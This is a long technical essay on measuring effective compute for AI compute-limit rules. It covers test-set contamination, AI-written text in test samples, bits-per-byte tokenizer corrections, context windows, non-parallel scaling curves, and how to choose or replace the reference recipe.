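In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions, to the training text of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve of the form E + k · C^(−γ) to the loss on the test solutions, where C is compute and E is the loss the curve approaches as compute grows. E was 3.59 with no copies and 0.03 with 316. Almost all the models trained with a single copy had a loss below 3.59, so no amount of compute on the clean curve would have matched them.

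When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even heavily contaminated models did no better than clean ones, so the models had not become better at mathematics. Loss was also more sensitive to leaks than the benchmark score, which stayed near its starting level with up to 10 leaked copies. A measurement of effective compute may therefore be harder to protect from leaks than an ordinary benchmark.

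The "infinite" gain is weaker evidence about frontier models. The floor of 3.59 comes from five small models, and a large model trained without a leak would almost certainly get below it. The leaked text was also a large share of the training data. One copy made up about 0.02% of the largest model's training text, and its share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be about 2,000 times smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues found that longer training on fresh text diluted the effect. But when they increased the training text in proportion to model size, larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

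The most common remedy is deduplication, which means searching the training text for long strings of words that also occur in the test and removing the matches. Yandex did this for some of its own benchmarks. An evaluator can also drop every test passage that occurs in the reference corpus or the developer's training text. Both methods require searching the developer's corpus, which outsiders rarely see, and both miss paraphrases. For that reason, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* did not try to remove test questions from one collection it used, in which 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens were web text rephrased by AI models.

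A secret test set also protects against paraphrases, as long as it stays secret. Sending it to a developer even once may end that secrecy, so the evaluator needs to run the model or control the computer it runs on. A sensible precaution is to use a new part of the set for each generation and measure the previous model on it again, so that both losses in the increment come from the same text. Even if the set stays secret, a developer can still collect more training text of the same kind, especially if the evaluator has published the domains and their weights.

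The third remedy is to use text written after the model's training data ends. None of the models can have trained on it, but it may quote or repeat older text, so it still needs deduplication. Because language and events change, this text also favors models with more recent training data. Suppose the reference corpus ends in 2024, the new model's training data ends in mid-2026, and the test text dates from late 2026. The new model's training data includes names and products that are missing from the reference corpus, which lowers its loss as if it had used more compute. The same effect inflates the increment if the new model's training data ends a year later than its predecessor's. Old text that nobody has put online, such as letters in an archive, avoids both leaks and this advantage, but there is less of it and it is a poor test of how well a model predicts modern code or science.

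### AI-written text in fresh samples

Fresh web text also contains more and more writing by AI models. Other language models tend to find this writing easy to predict, because a model usually picks words it considers probable. As the share of AI writing grows, average loss on new web samples should fall even for a model that hasn't changed. If an evaluator measured last year's model on last year's sample and this year's model on a new one, part of the apparent progress would come from the change of sample.

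Running the reference models on the new sample as well removes the part of this effect that all models share, but not the advantage a model gets from training on AI-written text. Recent corpora contain a lot of such text, and a reference corpus frozen years ago may contain very little. Suppose AI-written passages make up a tenth of the sample, and training on similar text lowers the new model's loss on them by 0.2. Its average loss then falls by 0.02. On the original curve of Hoffmann and colleagues, a drop of that size at a loss of 1.95 raises effective compute by a factor of about 1.7, even though the model is no better at predicting what people write. The advantage is probably largest when one of the developer's own earlier models generated the passages.

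Filtering out AI-written passages is difficult, and a filter that removes text that looks too predictable would also remove plain human prose, changing the test in another way. It is safer to collect text of known origin, for example by paying people to write it under supervision or transcribing recorded conversations. If a rule needs to cover AI-written text, the evaluator can treat that text as a separate domain with its own curve and a fixed weight, so that its growing share of the web doesn't change the result.

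## Correcting for tokenizers and context length

A model's loss on a given text depends on how it splits the text into tokens and how much preceding text it is given for each prediction. Ignoring either can make a measurement of effective compute wrong by a large factor.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Most developers build one with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni et al., 2026) found that Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, averages 4.57 bytes per token on English web text.

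Longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model splits "international" into the tokens "inter" and "national" and gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. Its losses are 2.30 and 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), an average of 1.50 per token. A second model reads the word as one token and gives it a probability of 0.05, so its loss is 3.00 per token. Both models give the word the same probability, but the second has twice the loss per token. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) notes that per-token scores are biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

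### Bits per byte

The number of bytes in a text is the same for every tokenizer, so evaluators divide the total loss by that number instead. Dividing by ln 2 as well converts nats to bits:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Suppose Model A has a loss of 2.00 nats per token and its tokenizer averages 4.4 bytes per token on the test text. Its loss is then 2.00 / (0.693 × 4.4) = 0.656 bits per byte. Model B has a loss of 1.85 nats per token at 4.0 bytes per token, or 0.667 bits per byte. Model A is therefore slightly better per byte, even though its loss per token is higher.

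Suppose the reference tokenizer also averages 4.4 bytes per token, and the reference curve is the original from Hoffmann and colleagues. Reading B's loss of 1.85 directly off the curve gives B 74 times A's effective compute. But converted to the reference tokenizer's units, B's loss is 1.85 × 4.4/4.0 = 2.035, which gives B half of A's effective compute.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also lists scores per word. On a fixed text, per-word scores give the same effective compute as bits per byte, because both divide the same total loss by a number that depends only on the text.

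The reference curve has to be in bits per byte too. If all the reference models share a tokenizer, the conversion divides every loss by the same constant, so E and k shrink by that factor and γ stays the same. At 4.4 bytes per token, an E of 1.69 nats per token becomes 0.554 bits per byte.

An evaluator shouldn't borrow E from another study, even one that uses bits per byte. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted an E of 0.68 for models with ordinary tokenizers, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.74. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) reports fitted values of E at two learning rates, which were 0.746 and 0.726 for a token-based model and 0.726 and 0.704 for a byte-based model. The lowest loss any model could reach on a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer or the learning rate, so these differences come from the training recipes and the fits.

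The average number of bytes per token must come from the test text as well. If an evaluator used the published 4.57 for Model A instead of the true 4.4, A's loss would appear 3.7% lower, and its effective compute would appear six times as high.

### What the conversion does not settle

A model can usually produce the same string as several different token sequences. With a vocabulary of a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, for example, it can write "cab" in four ways. The probability of the string is the sum over all of these sequences, but the usual score counts only the one the tokenizer produces. The counted probabilities can therefore sum to less than one over all possible strings, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, and the measured loss is slightly too high.

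*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that summing a text's probability over all its possible tokenizations is #P-hard, which makes a fast exact method unlikely. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated this sum in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) by sampling 30 tokenizations of each sequence. For GPT-2, the usual score, which uses only one tokenization, was 0.45% too high on Wikipedia, 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2.0% on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, a multilingual model, it was 0.1% too high on French and 1.3% on Basque. The gap was largest for long, rare words and for text unlike the training data.

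At a loss of 1.95 on Hoffmann and colleagues' original curve, a 0.5% error in the loss changes effective compute by a factor of 1.3, and a 2% error changes it by a factor of 2.9. Most of the error should cancel, because the usual score is also too high for the reference models. An evaluator can check whether it does by sampling tokenizations for the measured model and one reference model.

Some tokenizers alter the text before splitting it. The letter é, for instance, can take two or three bytes depending on how a program stores the accent, and some tokenizers convert one form to the other. *TokEval* (2026) therefore always divides the loss by the byte length of the original text. This doesn't help if the tokenizer discards information, for example by replacing rare characters with a single "unknown" token. The model then has less to predict, so its score is better than it should be.

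Bits per byte also can't show whether a model is better at one language than another. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Russian one and three for a Hindi one. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate models for several languages with 10²⁰ FLOP each. The best results were 0.960 bits per byte for English, 0.461 for Russian and 0.337 for Hindi. But a Russian translation of an English text takes about 2.0 times as many bytes, and a Hindi one 2.6 times as many. Per byte of the English original, the three results are 0.96, 0.92 and 0.88 bits. A test with several languages should therefore have a separate reference curve for each.

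Tokenizers split some languages much more finely than others. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), processing Amharic costs 7.4 times as much as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, but only 2.5 times as much with Gemma 4's. Fine splitting doesn't bias the unit, but it reduces how much text fits in a context window with a fixed number of tokens.

Byte-level models have no tokenizer, but the formula still works if each byte counts as one token. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare these models with ones that use tokenizers.

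### Counting the gain from a better tokenizer

Loss should be measured in a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as bits per byte. The tokenizer is still part of the training recipe, so if a new one lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute, the multiplier should include that gain. It will do so automatically if the evaluator compares bits per byte with each model using its own tokenizer.

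*Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known estimate of how much extra compute a poor tokenizer requires. It calculates the compute per word by multiplying the compute per token by the number of tokens per word. Training on a fixed set of German documents took up to 68% more compute with an English tokenizer than with a multilingual one. The choice made little difference on English documents. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) uses the same method to estimate that a tokenizer made for Portuguese saves 30% of training compute compared with Qwen3's tokenizer and 34% compared with that of IBM's Granite.

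These figures compare the compute needed to process the same text, not to reach the same loss, so they are not multipliers. A model that splits text more finely does more computation per byte, which may improve its predictions. Gundlach and colleagues take an estimate of 1.68x for tokenizers from the literature, presumably from Ali and colleagues, but leave it out of their totals because they consider it too uncertain.

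Limisiewicz and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained models with different tokenizers at equal compute and compared bits per byte. They tested single characters, BPE, BPE with 90% of its vocabulary disabled, and SuperBPE, which allows tokens to span several words. Interpolating between their results gives the compute each tokenizer needs to match ordinary BPE.

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Bits per byte at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | Compute relative to BPE, runs of 2 × 10²⁰ | Same, runs of 2 × 10²¹ |
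|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1.01 | 0.903 | 8.3x | 6.1x |
| BPE, 90% disabled | 3.71 | 0.847 | 1.2x | 0.96x |
| BPE | 4.57 | 0.848 | 1 | 1 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 0.858 | 1.2x | 1.5x |

Choosing among the three practical tokenizers changes effective compute by a factor of about 1.5 at most. The best number of bytes per token falls slowly as compute grows, so the gain depends on scale. However, the researchers used the same learning rate for all runs, and the 4% advantage of the reduced vocabulary could easily be noise.

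Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, object that bits per byte isn't neutral between tokenizers. They consider an untrained model that gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability. Its score is

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte but raises an untrained model's loss per token. Their product, the loss in bits per byte, is lowest on English web text at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Some untrained models score better than others because BPE has already learned from data which strings are common. If a tokenizer instead cuts text into blocks of equal length, an untrained model always scores exactly 8 bits per byte.

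Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score, models that make the same predictions get the same score, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third, so some tokenizers give untrained models a head start. The third property is the right one to give up when measuring effective compute, because a tokenizer's head start is part of what the recipe achieves. Training can also erase the head start. At a vocabulary of 200,000, an untrained model with SuperBPE scores 0.88 bits per byte better than one with BPE. In the trained models of Limisiewicz and colleagues, SuperBPE scored 0.01 bits per byte worse than BPE, though their BPE vocabulary was smaller.

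One proposed alternative, the unigram-normalized loss, measures how much a model's prediction of each token improves on one based only on the token's overall frequency. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this metric again divides by the number of tokens. Its reported correlation with bits per character was 0.989, but this came almost entirely from mixing models of different sizes. After they removed the average effect of size, it fell to 0.057.

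They also found that, among models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenizers, bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and programming. This is a bigger problem for a rule about capabilities than their other finding. In a separate analysis of 49 models on multiple-choice questions, most of the difference in bits per byte came from how likely a model was to respond with any of the listed options, which doesn't affect accuracy. The benchmark scores were noisy, which could have hidden a small benefit.

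An evaluator should therefore report how much of a multiplier comes from the tokenizer, which requires a few extra reference runs with the developer's tokenizer. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best amount of English training text is about 60 bytes per parameter, almost regardless of the tokenizer, so these runs should hold bytes per parameter constant, not tokens per parameter.

### How context changes the loss

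Models predict tokens better when they have more preceding text. The simplest way to score a long text is to cut it into separate blocks, but then the first token of each block has no context, and the average token has only half a block. With a sliding window, the evaluator moves the block forward a little at a time and scores only the new tokens, so nearly all of them have almost a full block of context.

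*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyzes a contest in which OpenAI asked participants to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. Evaluating a model with a window that moved 64 tokens at a time, instead of in blocks of 1,024 tokens, lowered its score by 0.032 bits per byte without any change to the model. That is about a fifth of the total improvement in the contest, from 1.224 to 1.058. In the BPE models of Limisiewicz and colleagues, a drop of this size from 0.889 took 2.8 times the compute. The gain from moving the window in small steps is probably smaller for longer windows, since extra context helps less and less.

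An evaluation window that is too long can also distort the comparison. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained a BPE model on sequences of 512 tokens, which cover only about 900 bytes of code because its vocabulary is small. The model scored 0.600 bits per byte on code within that length but 0.843 on 2,048-byte windows, which contain more tokens than it had ever seen at once. A byte-level model trained on the same data scored 0.656 when both models had the same context, so the choice of window alone could reverse the ranking.

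The evaluator also has to decide how to handle document boundaries. The start of a document is hard to predict, so a test set of short documents gives a higher loss than one of long documents. If a context window contains several documents, the model gets unrelated text as context, which some models handle better because they trained on text packed that way.

Some participants in the contest let the model keep learning from the test text after scoring each part. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes one such entry, which reset the model at every document boundary. The entry was valid under the rules, but it made a better model harder to distinguish from a better way of scoring. In a measurement of effective compute, this method would credit the training recipe with learning that happened during the test.

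### A fixed protocol

The following rules would remove most of these differences:

1. Divide by the bytes of the original text. If a tokenizer can't reproduce a document exactly, leave that document out for every model.
2. Split each document with the model's own tokenizer, and count only the tokenization it produces.
3. Give every model the same context, measured in bytes. For example, use windows of up to 8,192 bytes, move them forward 512 bytes at a time, and score each byte once. Where a token crosses the edge of a scored range, move the edge for all models.
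4. Start every document without context from earlier ones. Models that expect a start marker get one, but it doesn't count towards the loss.
5. Keep the model's parameters fixed, and don't let it look anything up.
6. Add up the loss over all documents in a domain before dividing by their total bytes. Averaging the documents' scores would give short documents too much weight.

The reference models need training sequences long enough to cover the 8,192-byte window. At 4.4 bytes per token, that is about 1,900 tokens, but code or Amharic may need several times as many. Sequences of 8,192 tokens are enough for any text if every token covers at least one byte.

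A frontier model may be able to use far more context than the short sequences the reference models were trained on. This ability is real, but those reference models may never match it, however much compute they get. The evaluator should measure it separately on long documents, with reference models trained for that length.

Moving the window in such small steps multiplies the compute needed for scoring by about 16. Scoring a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million test tokens still takes only roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

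## When the multiplier changes with scale

The multiplier between two recipes changes with training compute if their scaling curves aren't parallel. The measured size of an increase in effective compute then depends partly on which recipe is the reference. If the curves are parallel, either reference gives the correct increase when a developer scales up an unchanged recipe.

### A difference in slope does not cancel

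Suppose the reference recipe and a newer recipe approach the same irreducible loss E, but at different rates:

L_ref(C) = E + k_ref · C^(−a_ref)

L_new(C) = E + k_new · C^(−a_new)

The exponents a_ref and a_new play the role that γ played earlier. A model trained with the newer recipe and compute C has the effective compute C_eff at which the two losses are equal:

k_ref · C_eff^(−a_ref) = k_new · C^(−a_new)

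Solving for C_eff gives

C_eff = K · C^r, with r = a_new / a_ref and K = (k_ref / k_new)^(1/a_ref)

The multiplier and the increment follow:

multiplier = C_eff / C = K · C^(r − 1)

increment = (C₂ / C₁)^r

K, which measures a constant advantage of one recipe over the other, cancels out of the increment, but the slope ratio r does not. If r is 1, the curves are parallel and a tenfold increase in compute counts as 10x. If r is 1.2, it counts as 16x, and a hundredfold increase counts as 250x.

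### Measured slopes for three recipes

The best-known measurements of such slopes come from Gundlach and colleagues (revised 2026), who compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM and with an older-style Transformer. The older-style Transformer used an earlier activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning rate schedule. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. The LSTMs had a single layer because two layers did worse at every scale.

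All the models trained on C4 web text with GPT-2's tokenizer, in sequences of 128 tokens. Each trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, so that no run would stop short of the best loss for its compute. For each recipe, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and fitted a rule to the best rates. They then took the lowest losses from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, which was close to the best fit for all three recipes, and fitted a power law to the result.

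The exponents show what happens when a developer scales up the modern Transformer and an evaluator measures the step against each recipe.

| Reference recipe | Exponent | Slope ratio r | 10x the compute counts as | Compute increase allowed by a 10x limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 1 | 10x | 10x |
| Older Transformer | 0.089 | 1.04 | 11x | 9.1x |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 1.39 | 24x | 5.3x |

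With the LSTM as the reference, a developer who only increased compute would exceed a 10x limit on effective compute growth after a 5.3x increase. Using the older Transformer as the reference would give nearly the right answer. So would using a modern Transformer trained with an older optimizer, because the older optimizer left the slope of the scaling curve almost unchanged.

The gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer widened within a fairly small range of losses. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 reduces the distance to E from 3.4 to 2.5. According to the fitted exponents, the Transformer must increase its compute about 27-fold to do this and the LSTM about 98-fold, so the gap should grow 3.6-fold, which matches the measurements.

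The confidence intervals of the exponents are no wider than ±0.001, but they cover only the scatter of the points around the line. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the choice of E and the training text. Exponents from different studies are also not comparable. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 for a Transformer with a different tokenizer and different text, so an evaluator should calculate r only from curves measured on the same text in the same unit.

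### How far the slopes can be extrapolated

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the level for notable models of 2023. They estimate the total multiplier over the LSTM at that scale to be 3,360x. Switching from the LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule for splitting compute contributes a factor of 352, and correcting the split contributes another 3.7. The improvements they treated as constant across scales contribute only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

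This total depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues changed that gap by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x when they kept the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, and from 17x to 2.16 million x when they kept the coefficient k fixed instead. The narrower range is fairer, because fixing k also shifts the predicted losses within the range of the experiments.

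Epoch AI criticized an earlier version of the paper, which put the gain at over 20,000x at 10²³ FLOP, for "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. It added that the way the gain depends on scale might itself change with scale. Both objections also apply to the revised version, and the extrapolation for the LSTM is even longer. Matching a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP requires extending the LSTM's curve past 10²⁵ FLOP, but the LSTM runs ended at about 10¹⁷. Nobody knows whether the LSTM would follow the same power law across those eight orders of magnitude.

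Increments in effective compute are less sensitive than the total to the gap between the two exponents. If the Transformer's exponent stays at 0.093 and the gap changes by 25% in either direction, a tenfold increase in compute counts as 18x to 34x against the LSTM, instead of 24x. That range is still far too wide for a rule, but it is much narrower than the 74-fold range in the total. Increments vary less because they depend only on the curves between two models, while the total depends on the curves all the way from the small runs to the frontier.

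### Apparent progress without new algorithms

Measuring against a fixed old reference curve can show algorithmic progress in years when nobody improved an algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical case in which developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only added compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold over that range of compute, a method that assumes constant multipliers would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, or about 39% a year.

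The same effect explains why, in the example from Gundlach and colleagues, the multiplier of sparse Transformers grows by 63% a year against the LSTM but stays at 2x against a dense Transformer. The hypothetical developer in the example adds compute every year and keeps the same recipe, so the 63% growth comes from added compute rather than new inventions. A forecaster who extended the 63% into a period of constant compute would predict progress that nothing would cause.

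*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore rejects the usual model in which capabilities equal training compute times an efficiency factor. It considers an extreme alternative in which an improvement helps only as long as there is enough compute to use it, so capabilities stagnate when compute stops growing. It calls the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues conclusive, which is too strong for experiments with models of under 30 million parameters. It also offers another explanation for their result, that developers may have found improvements that favor large scales because they were scaling up. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for and found improvements that favor small runs instead.

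The policy consequences depend on which explanation is right. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if most improvements need scale, a cap on training compute would slow progress more than people have assumed. Slowing algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing would be harder, since the advantage of a scale-dependent improvement becomes more obvious with each larger run. Under a limit on increments, a change that looked negligible when a developer adopted it may therefore enlarge the measured steps years later.

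### Sparse models gain more at larger scales

The constant 2x for mixture of experts is probably wrong. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, and Forethought points to two papers that found larger gains that grow with compute. This matters more for current measurements than the LSTM case does, because an evaluator may well use a dense reference to measure sparse models.

An earlier paper, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), found the opposite trend: the benefit of adding experts shrinks as models grow, though it should persist beyond 900 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) attributed this result to the amount of training text. The earlier study had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, so the larger ones were increasingly undertrained, and sparse models need longer training before they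 outperform dense ones.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a scaling law to over 100 experiments that varied model size, amount of text and expert size, then used it to find the best combination for each compute budget. A sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and above 10²⁵ FLOP the multiplier exceeded 40x.

The second figure is another long extrapolation. Their largest sparse models had 3.7 billion parameters but used only about one in 43 of them for each token, so the longest run took no more than about 10²⁰ FLOP. Their fitted irreducible loss was 0.47 for both kinds of model, far below the 1.69 of Hoffmann and colleagues or the 1.9 of Gundlach and colleagues. An irreducible loss that low may fit small models well but give the wrong slope for large ones.

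In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and also found that the multiplier grows as a power of compute. They fitted separate tuning rules for sparse and dense models, because sparse ones work best with larger batches. For a model that activates about 3% of its experts, they predicted a multiplier of over 7x at 10²² FLOP.

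To test the prediction, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This supports a large gain at that scale, but it doesn't measure the distance between two compute-optimal curves, because both models were trained on far more text than is compute-optimal for their size. The sparse model was trained on over 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

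The two papers report very different multipliers, 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in one and 7x at 10²² FLOP in the other. Their growth rates are much closer. Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply that the multiplier rises by about 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, and Tian and colleagues' formula implies roughly 25%. Measured against a dense reference, a tenfold increase in a sparse model's compute would therefore count as 11x to 13x, and a fourfold increase as 4.3x to 4.6x. An evaluator could tolerate an error of this size, but it always goes in the same direction and accumulates over model generations.

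At very small scales, the multiplier can fall below 1. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), every sparse model with 10 or 20 million active parameters did worse than a dense one when trained on the usual amount of text. With 5 to 20 times as much text, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the sparse models did better. An evaluator who compared the two designs only in the smallest runs would conclude that sparsity wastes compute.

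Other changes to the architecture may also steepen the curve. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found the largest effect from growing a model during training, for example by running its layers more times in a loop. A 7.4-billion-parameter model of this kind matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, with about 20 times less compute. This comparison alone is weak evidence about the slope, since GPT-3 dates from 2020 and better training text probably accounts for part of the difference. The efficiency gain also increased with scale, which is more relevant to the slope.

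### Data filtering may lose its value

An improvement's multiplier can also shrink as compute grows. Developers filter web text because filtering helps at ordinary compute budgets, but it also discards text that a large enough training run may need.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text many times and tuning the weight decay. They then averaged each model's loss on three other text collections.

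The unfiltered sample gave the highest loss with little compute but the lowest, 3.37, with the most compute. Only models with at least 330 million parameters benefited from the unfiltered data in this way. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, however long they trained.

Large models seem able to keep bad text from interfering with what they learn from good text, and they even learn something from very poor text. Adding documents with shuffled words lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model that trained for long enough. The filtered datasets, by contrast, ran out of new text early.

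Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using only the RefinedWeb filter. The larger the sample, the more compute it took for the unfiltered text to outperform the filtered text. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that this would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute they estimate for today's largest pretraining runs. Two ways of extrapolating gave similar answers, but both extend the trend to a pool 24,000 times the size of the largest sample.

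For now, filtering should still help frontier models, though perhaps less than it helps small ones. Suppose an evaluator uses unfiltered text for the reference recipe and measures models from a developer who filters. The developer's multiplier starts above 1 and falls as compute grows, so r is below 1 and a true tenfold increase in compute is measured as less than tenfold. A scale-dependent improvement can therefore make steps look too small as well as too large.

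### When the reference never reaches the model's loss

In the filtering experiment, suppose the reference recipe uses one of the filtered versions and the model was trained on the unfiltered sample. The model's loss of 3.37 is lower than the reference recipe reached with any amount of compute. No C satisfies L_ref(C) = 3.37, so the model's effective compute is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this in their formal definition, and Tian and colleagues define their multiplier only where a matching dense budget exists.

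Trouble starts before the loss reaches that point. If the two recipes level off at different losses, E_ref and E_new, the slope ratio is no longer constant. Differentiating both curves with respect to ln C gives its value at each loss L:

r(L) = (a_new / a_ref) · (L − E_new) / (L − E_ref)

As an invented example, let both exponents be 0.15, with floors of 1.85 for the reference and 1.80 for the new recipe.

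| Loss L | r(L) | A 1% increase in compute counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 2.00 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 1.90 | 2 | 2% |
| 1.86 | 6 | 6% |
| 1.85 | infinite | undefined |

The two recipes' losses approach their own floors at the same relative rate, and small runs with losses above 2.30 would show nearly parallel curves. Near the reference's floor, ordinary scaling produces very large increases in measured effective compute.

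Kim and colleagues provide a real case in their experiments with a fixed 200 million tokens of text. With well-tuned weight decay, they fitted the loss of a single model with N billion parameters as

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The floor of 3.43 is the loss the fit predicts for an infinitely large model. When the outputs of separately trained 300-million-parameter models are averaged, the loss levels off at 3.34 as models are added, or at 3.27 with settings chosen for large groups. A group of only three models had a loss below 3.43, so according to the fit, no single model trained with the first recipe would match it.

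Just above the floor, tiny differences in loss greatly change the size of the matching model. By the formula, a loss of 3.45 corresponds to a single model with about 2.5 billion parameters, and a loss of 3.44 to one with about 5 billion. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds moved the estimated floors by up to 0.02. If the true floor were 3.41, a loss of 3.43 would correspond to about 2.5 billion parameters instead of infinitely many.

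A floor can also come from the fitting method. When *Olmo Hybrid* compared a Transformer with a hybrid that replaces some of its attention layers with recurrent ones, the first fit gave the hybrid a lower irreducible loss. With the exponents held fixed, the Transformer's was lower, at 1.569 compared with 1.597 for the hybrid. The hybrid's apparent advantage was probably an artifact of the first fit. An evaluator who trusted that fit could have concluded that no Transformer could match the loss of a good enough hybrid.

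In theory, the floor should depend only on the text. Krajewski and colleagues argue that no architecture can change how unpredictable the text is, so they use one floor for all their sparse models. A shared floor is the right default for recipes with unlimited fresh text, but it fails if a recipe has its own limit, such as a small corpus.

If a model's effective compute is undefined, the evaluator should report a lower bound, such as "more than 10²⁵ FLOP", using the largest effective compute that the definition can still measure. The evaluator should not treat the value as infinite, because a rule that limits increases in effective compute would then block a model that improved its loss by only 0.01. The evaluator should instead measure the model and its predecessor against a newer recipe that can reach both losses.

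### Keeping or replacing the reference

An evaluator can deal with curves that aren't parallel in four ways. The first is to keep the same reference permanently. The second is to replace the reference on a schedule and multiply the increments from before and after each change, which is called chaining. The third is to measure each model against its predecessor's recipe, so the reference changes with every new recipe. The fourth is to publish the multiplier as a function of compute.

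Fixed and chained references disagree even if only scale changes. Suppose P is an old reference recipe and Q is a newer one whose exponent is 1.25 times as large. A developer trains four models with Q, each with ten times the compute of the one before.

| Reference | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P throughout | 17.8x | 17.8x | 17.8x | 5,600x |
| P, then Q from the third step | 17.8x | 17.8x | 10x | 3,200x |
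| P, then Q from the second step | 17.8x | 10x | 10x | 1,800x |
| Q throughout | 10x | 10x | 10x | 1,000x |

The models and their losses are the same in every row. The total depends on when somebody replaced the reference, so a chained total partly reflects administrative decisions. The developer would also get the result in the last row by measuring each model against its predecessor's recipe, since all four use Q.

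Chaining can even show a gain when the loss hasn't improved. Suppose Model 1 uses recipe P and Model 2 uses recipe Q, and P would need 17.8 times Model 1's compute to match Model 2's loss. Model 3 then comes out with the same loss as Model 1, which Q could reach with a tenth of Model 2's compute. Multiplying 17.8 by one tenth gives a net gain of about 1.8x, even though Models 1 and 3 have the same loss. This can't happen with a fixed reference, because effective compute then depends only on the loss.

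A fixed reference also captures the larger gains from a steeper scaling curve. If a future recipe gained as much from doubling its compute as today's recipes gain from a thousandfold increase, each doubling would count as 1,000x against today's reference. It would count as only 2x against the new recipe itself, so a 4x limit measured that way would allow it. A rule based on the predecessor's recipe would catch the switch to the new recipe but would then allow each of these doublings.

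A fixed reference has to be extrapolated further with every generation, and frontier models may eventually fall below its floor. Measuring against the predecessor's recipe avoids this, because the evaluator only has to extend the curve one step beyond an existing model. The slopes are also likely to be similar. But the curve then has to come from the developer's own recipe, which outsiders can't check, and one company's steps can't be compared with another's.

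Replacing the reference on a schedule is a reasonable compromise for a rule that covers several companies, as long as the numerical limit changes too. If P and Q share the same floor, an increment measured against one can be converted to the other:

increment against Q = (increment against P)^(a_P / a_Q)

A 10x limit against P corresponds to 6.3x against Q, because both allow the same relative fall in L − E. A regulator that switched to Q and kept the 10x limit would loosen the rule without saying so. If the regulator thinks 10x against Q is the better limit, it should choose that limit deliberately, based on how much progress it wants to allow.

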